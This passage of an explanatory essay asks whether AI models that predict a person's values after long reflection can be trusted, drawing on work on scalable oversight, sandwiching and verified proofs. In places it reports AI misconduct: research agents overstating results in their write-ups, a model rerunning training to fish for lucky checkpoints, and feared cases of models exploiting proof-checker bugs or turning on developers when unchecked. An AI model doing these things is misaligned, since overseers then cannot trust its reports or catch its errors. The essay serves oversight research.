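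### Three claims behind a training proxy

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute follow Leike in placing research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Experts agree on which answers are right in a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but may disagree in a fuzzy one, such as judging what a research paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognize a picture of a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one.

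Predicting Ruth's verdict after a month is close to a crisp task, because she can report the verdict and anyone can compare it with the prediction. Someone grading a prediction of her verdict after fifty years can only judge whether it seems plausible.

Bowkis and colleagues say that, strictly, the case for training on a proxy rests on three claims. The versions of these claims for value prediction are inferences from the originals.

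| Claim | For value prediction | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the proxy reliably indicates success at the true task | A model that predicts a month of reflection well also predicts fifty fully informed years well | No, because nobody can score the fifty-year predictions |
| This link survives the move from training to real use | The link still holds for people and questions unlike those in the training data | No, for the same reason |
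| Performance survives the move to real use | The model is as accurate for new people and questions as it was in training | Yes for a month, no for fifty years |

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move to real use, because developers can keep training a model on data collected while people use it. Ruth's developer could pay some users to reflect for a month on the questions they had asked, and train the model on their verdicts. That would keep the one-month predictions accurate but would provide no evidence for the first claim.

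The developer could test that claim at shorter depths, for example by ranking twenty models by how well they predict verdicts after a day of reflection, then checking whether the same models predict best at a month and a year. The claim would already have failed if the best models at a day were no better than the others at a year. If the ranking held, the claim would have real support, but only over a range in which Ruth's character and concepts change little.

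Good results at several depths can be weaker evidence than they seem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe but share an assumption about how such systems work. If the assumption is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Tests at a minute, a day and a month can have a similar problem, because a flaw that doesn't show at a minute may not show at a month either. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being reliable at fifty years, a reliable model passes every test, and an unreliable one passes any given test half the time. If an unreliable model's results were independent, it would pass all three tests one time in eight, and three passes would raise the chance that the model is reliable to 89%. If unreliable models instead pass either all three tests or none, three passes raise the chance to only 67%, the same as one pass would.

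### Leike's leap of faith

Leike accepted that his team's weak-to-strong method had this problem. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he wrote that using it on tasks without ground truth means taking, to some extent, a "leap of faith on generalization", and that he was not a fan of that. People might have plenty of evidence from other tasks, and might check a few rare cases at great expense. But a superhuman model would probably understand which answers nobody could check, and he thought it would be natural for the model to turn on its developers at that point.

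He suggested using the method for validation instead. Developers would train their main model with scalable oversight, then evaluate it with a second model trained by weak-to-strong methods on human labels. For value prediction, one system might simulate Ruth's reflection step by step while another, trained directly on people's verdicts, predicted her conclusion. If they disagreed, at least one would be wrong. Agreement would be less informative, because both systems would have learned from much the same pretraining text.

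Leike also described many alignment techniques as consistency checks. A model that passed enough of them would be either truthful or an incredibly consistent liar. One of his checks is that a model's statements should obey the laws of probability, which people can apply to predictions they can't score. For example, a model might give these answers about Ruth:

- There is a 70% chance that she will oppose fish farming after one year.
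- If she opposes it then, there is a 90% chance that she will oppose it after fifty years.
- If she doesn't, there is a 40% chance that she will oppose it after fifty years.

The model's other three answers imply a fifty-year probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. If the model answers 95% when asked directly, at least one of its four answers is wrong. If it answers 75%, it passes the check, but its answers could still be wrong even though they are consistent.

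### Sandwiching

Researchers can practice deciding when to trust a model's answers that they can't check, by using questions that somebody else can answer. In 2021 Cotra, who co-wrote the diamond example, proposed a way to do this called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts use the model to do a task they couldn't do reliably alone, and decide for themselves when its work is good enough. The experts only judge the result at the end. If the non-experts were wrong to trust it, the researchers try another method. They want to find one that works the first time without experts, since nobody will have expert answers when it matters.

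Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, using existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants could only chat with the model, and they saw the correct answer after each question. Some answered specialized exam questions, while others had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story.

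| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, after combining their answers | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone. The results cover only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person in each group who did far better unaided than the others.

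Participants were also sometimes confident and wrong. When their combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use. Participants working on the stories found the model more helpful with facts than with interpretation. For example, it was more likely to make things up when asked about a story's message. Current models are much better, but a question about Ruth's values is more like a question about a story's message than one about its facts.

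### Who could play the expert for Ruth?

Sandwiching requires someone who knows the answers, and nobody knows what Ruth would conclude after fifty years. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of known answers for research tasks: tasks that only specialists can judge, and research completed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Value prediction has a rough equivalent of each.

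The equivalent of a specialist is someone who has already reflected for longer, such as a philosopher who has written about animals for thirty years. But the philosopher may have chosen the subject because of a concern for animals that Ruth doesn't share. A doctor and a patient who disagree about a dose want the same outcome, and at least one of them is mistaken, whereas Ruth and the philosopher may disagree about salmon because they care about different things. An experiment that scored the philosopher's answer as correct would reward a model for predicting what philosophers think. Two philosophers with that much experience may also disagree.

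Records of people who have changed their minds are the equivalent of completed research. A long survey might contain someone's views at 25 and again at 75, a span that no new experiment can cover soon. However, only some of the change in views came from reflection, because those years also brought illness, marriage and changes in what everyone else thought. The model may also have seen the later views in its training data. Jang and colleagues found that models could recall the result of the Korean nuclear poll when asked directly. Researchers could use only changes of mind that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, but for a recent model that leaves a year or two. They could instead pretrain a model on nothing written after 1975 and have it predict views in 2025, but it would have much less text to train on.

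The best substitute for the expert's answer is Ruth's own verdict after a month of reflection. After ten minutes' thought, she would use a model to predict that verdict and say how confident she is in the prediction. Then she would spend the month reflecting. Other participants should reflect without seeing a prediction, in case seeing one influences the result. This would test whether people can tell when to trust a model's predictions about them, which the missing experiment on training would not. But it can't test predictions about longer reflection than people are willing to complete.

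*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a question about scalable oversight: what should an overseer do when a system trained this way appears to be misbehaving? Ruth would face this question if a model predicted that she would come to accept something she now finds repugnant. In a sandwiching experiment, she would eventually find out whether the prediction was right, but in the fifty-year case she would have only her present reaction, which deep reflection is supposed to be able to change.

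One could also avoid extrapolating from easy to hard. In an online post, Ansh suggests training AI systems on subjects that are already difficult but that people can judge well, such as the design of secure cryptography, and relying on the skill to carry over to AI safety. The two subjects may be equally hard, and cryptography may be further along only because people have worked on it more. But in a footnote, Ansh doubts that this would be easier than extrapolating from easy cases if the target were population ethics, which asks how many people should exist and how well off they should be. The doubt probably applies to Ruth's question too.

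### Proofs that people could check afterwards

In mathematics, AI systems have gone well beyond what their supervisors could do, and people have been able to check afterwards whether the answers were right. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Within days, 3 of the 372 proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, together less than 5%.

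In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge released only the code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) They confirmed four things:

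1. The formal statement in Mathlib says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent programs accept the proof as valid.

People also had to consider whether they could trust the checking programs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in these programs, and that some people wondered whether a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen a model try this unprompted, but he built a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

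These results are good evidence for the first premise in mathematics, because the models solved problems that no person had solved. They support the fourth premise much less. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof because they could check it, and they would have had to check it no matter how well Claude had done on easier theorems. A theorem also stays proven, as djbinder (2026) puts it in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, whereas Ruth's verdict after a month may not last the year.

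### Research without a proof checker

AI systems did much worse in 2026 at research where success was harder to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper they hadn't seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and the other achieved no improvement. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so the researchers had to check every claim.

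In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the researchers found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results. They failed mainly because of poor judgment. One agent tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example". A developer could make the same mistake with the fourth premise by seeing a model succeed at a few depths and concluding that it would succeed at all of them.

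The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Later models may do better. But the study shows that the evaluation depended heavily on reviewers who had spent months on the same question. It was a kind of sandwiching experiment, with the original authors as the experts.

The agents' own AI reviews did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts later did. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the AI reviewers could recognize good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One outside AI tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight. Someone who used AI reviewers to grade predictions about Ruth's fifty years would have the same difficulty, with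 no original authors to settle the matter.

Predicting values at that depth is therefore much more like open-ended research than mathematics. It would fail the first of the four checks on the Riemann proof, because there is no agreed statement of what process of reflection the model should predict. And no rule of logic determines whether a conversation in Ruth's twelfth year would change her mind.

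### Picking the highest score

Even a model that is accurate on average may fail when used to choose among many options. Imagine that a government uses a model to score 1,000 proposals for reforming fish farming from 0 to 100, according to how strongly people would endorse them after long reflection. For 990 of them, the true score is between 0 and 90 and the model is never off by more than 1 point. The other ten have a true score of 10, but the model gives them 95, perhaps because they come with moving essays. If the government picks the proposal with the highest score, it will choose one of those ten.

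The error is 1 point for 990 of the proposals and 85 points for the ten bad ones, so the average error is only 1.84 points. But if the government adopts the proposal with the highest score, it will pick one of the ten bad ones. A test on 50 randomly chosen proposals would probably not reveal the problem, because it would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

Optimization pressure has this effect because a search for whatever scores highest finds the cases where the score is too high, however rare they are. A more powerful AI system could do more damage with the same model, because it could keep writing new proposals until the model badly overrated one. When Leike suggested using weak-to-strong training to build models that score other models' work, he noted that his team had not yet studied how well such a model would stand up to optimization.

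Selection does less harm when the errors are small and random. If the true scores and the errors both followed bell curves of the same width, the winning proposal would on average be only half as far above the mean as its score suggested. It would still be better than most, though someone might expect too much of it. Something like this happened in Epoch AI's experiment, where both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky result. One described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained.

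Training can also create optimization pressure if it rewards a model for human approval. Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes about what people would conclude. Reviewers catch 90% of the 80 mistakes where the predicted verdict sounds callous or silly, but only 10% of the 20 where it sounds wise. If training removes exactly the mistakes that reviewers catch, 8 callous or silly ones and 18 wise-sounding ones remain.

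The model has improved from 100 mistakes to 26, but reviewers would overestimate the improvement. A similar review would catch 74 of the original mistakes but only about 9 of the remaining 26. Reviewers would therefore think the model made about an eighth as many mistakes as before, when it really made about a quarter as many. The example is optimistic, because it assumes that training never teaches the model new mistakes that sound wise.

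The government could reduce the pressure by not always choosing the highest-scoring proposal. If it chose at random from the 100 best-scoring proposals, the chance of getting one of the ten bad ones would fall from 100% to 10%. It could also use the model only to veto proposals that people had written for other reasons. A veto would lose much of its value if an AI system kept revising a rejected proposal until it passed.

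### How much confidence a use requires

The fourth premise doesn't have to justify every use of a prediction. A reasonable reply to these worries is that people could use value prediction for modest, reversible decisions, which require much less confidence than irreversible ones.

A policy that can be reversed can be justified with much less confidence than one that can't. Suppose a ban on fish farming would do one unit of good a year if people would endorse it after long reflection, and three units of harm a year if they would not. Let p be the probability that they would. A ban that nobody could lift for fifty years is better than no ban if 50p is greater than 150(1 − p), which means p must be above 75%. Now suppose the government tries the ban for two years, learns whether people would endorse it after long reflection, and keeps it for the rest of the fifty years only if they would. The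 trial is worthwhile if 50p is greater than 6(1 − p), which means p must be above about 11%.

The difference depends on the government learning from the trial. If it learned nothing and the ban ended after two years, the ban would be worth trying only if 2p > 6(1 − p), which puts the threshold at 75% again. A real trial would show what happened to food prices and farmers' incomes, and perhaps how people felt about the ban once they were used to it. It would not show what they would think after fifty years with full information. Reversibility therefore helps much more with the parts of a prediction that experience can correct than with the parts that no one can ever check.

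Bowkis and colleagues also argue that science can survive bad judgments if later work exposes them. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, and gave it up after experiments and a better theory. But a developer may not get a second chance after releasing a dangerous AI system. A government that gave an AI system permanent authority to act on its predictions of people's values might not get one either.

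The safest uses leave the judgment to Ruth. A model might predict that she will come to care about how farms stun fish, and which facts and arguments would persuade her. She can then look into them. If she finds them unconvincing, she has lost only the evening she spent on them. Used this way, the prediction helps her decide what to think about next and hardly depends on the fourth premise.

Even this use has a risk at scale. If a chatbot tells millions of people that they will eventually oppose fish farming, some may come to oppose it because of the prediction, which will then seem to have been accurate. To detect this, developers would have to compare those users with people who never heard the prediction.

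Irreversible decisions need far more confidence. If the harm from being wrong would be 99 times the benefit of being right, the probability of being right has to be above 99%. Bowman and colleagues' participants fell well short of that accuracy even on the exam questions they were most confident about.

Even if p passes the threshold, an immediate ban may not be justified if the government could learn more by waiting. At a p of 80%, an immediate fifty-year ban has an expected value of 50 × 0.8 − 150 × 0.2, or 10 units. Waiting ten years would be worth 40 × 0.8, or 32 units, if the government learned in that time whether people would endorse the ban and imposed it for the remaining forty years only if they would. The two-year trial would be worth about 39. But if the government learned nothing in ten years, imposing the ban then would be worth only 8 units, less than imposing it immediately.
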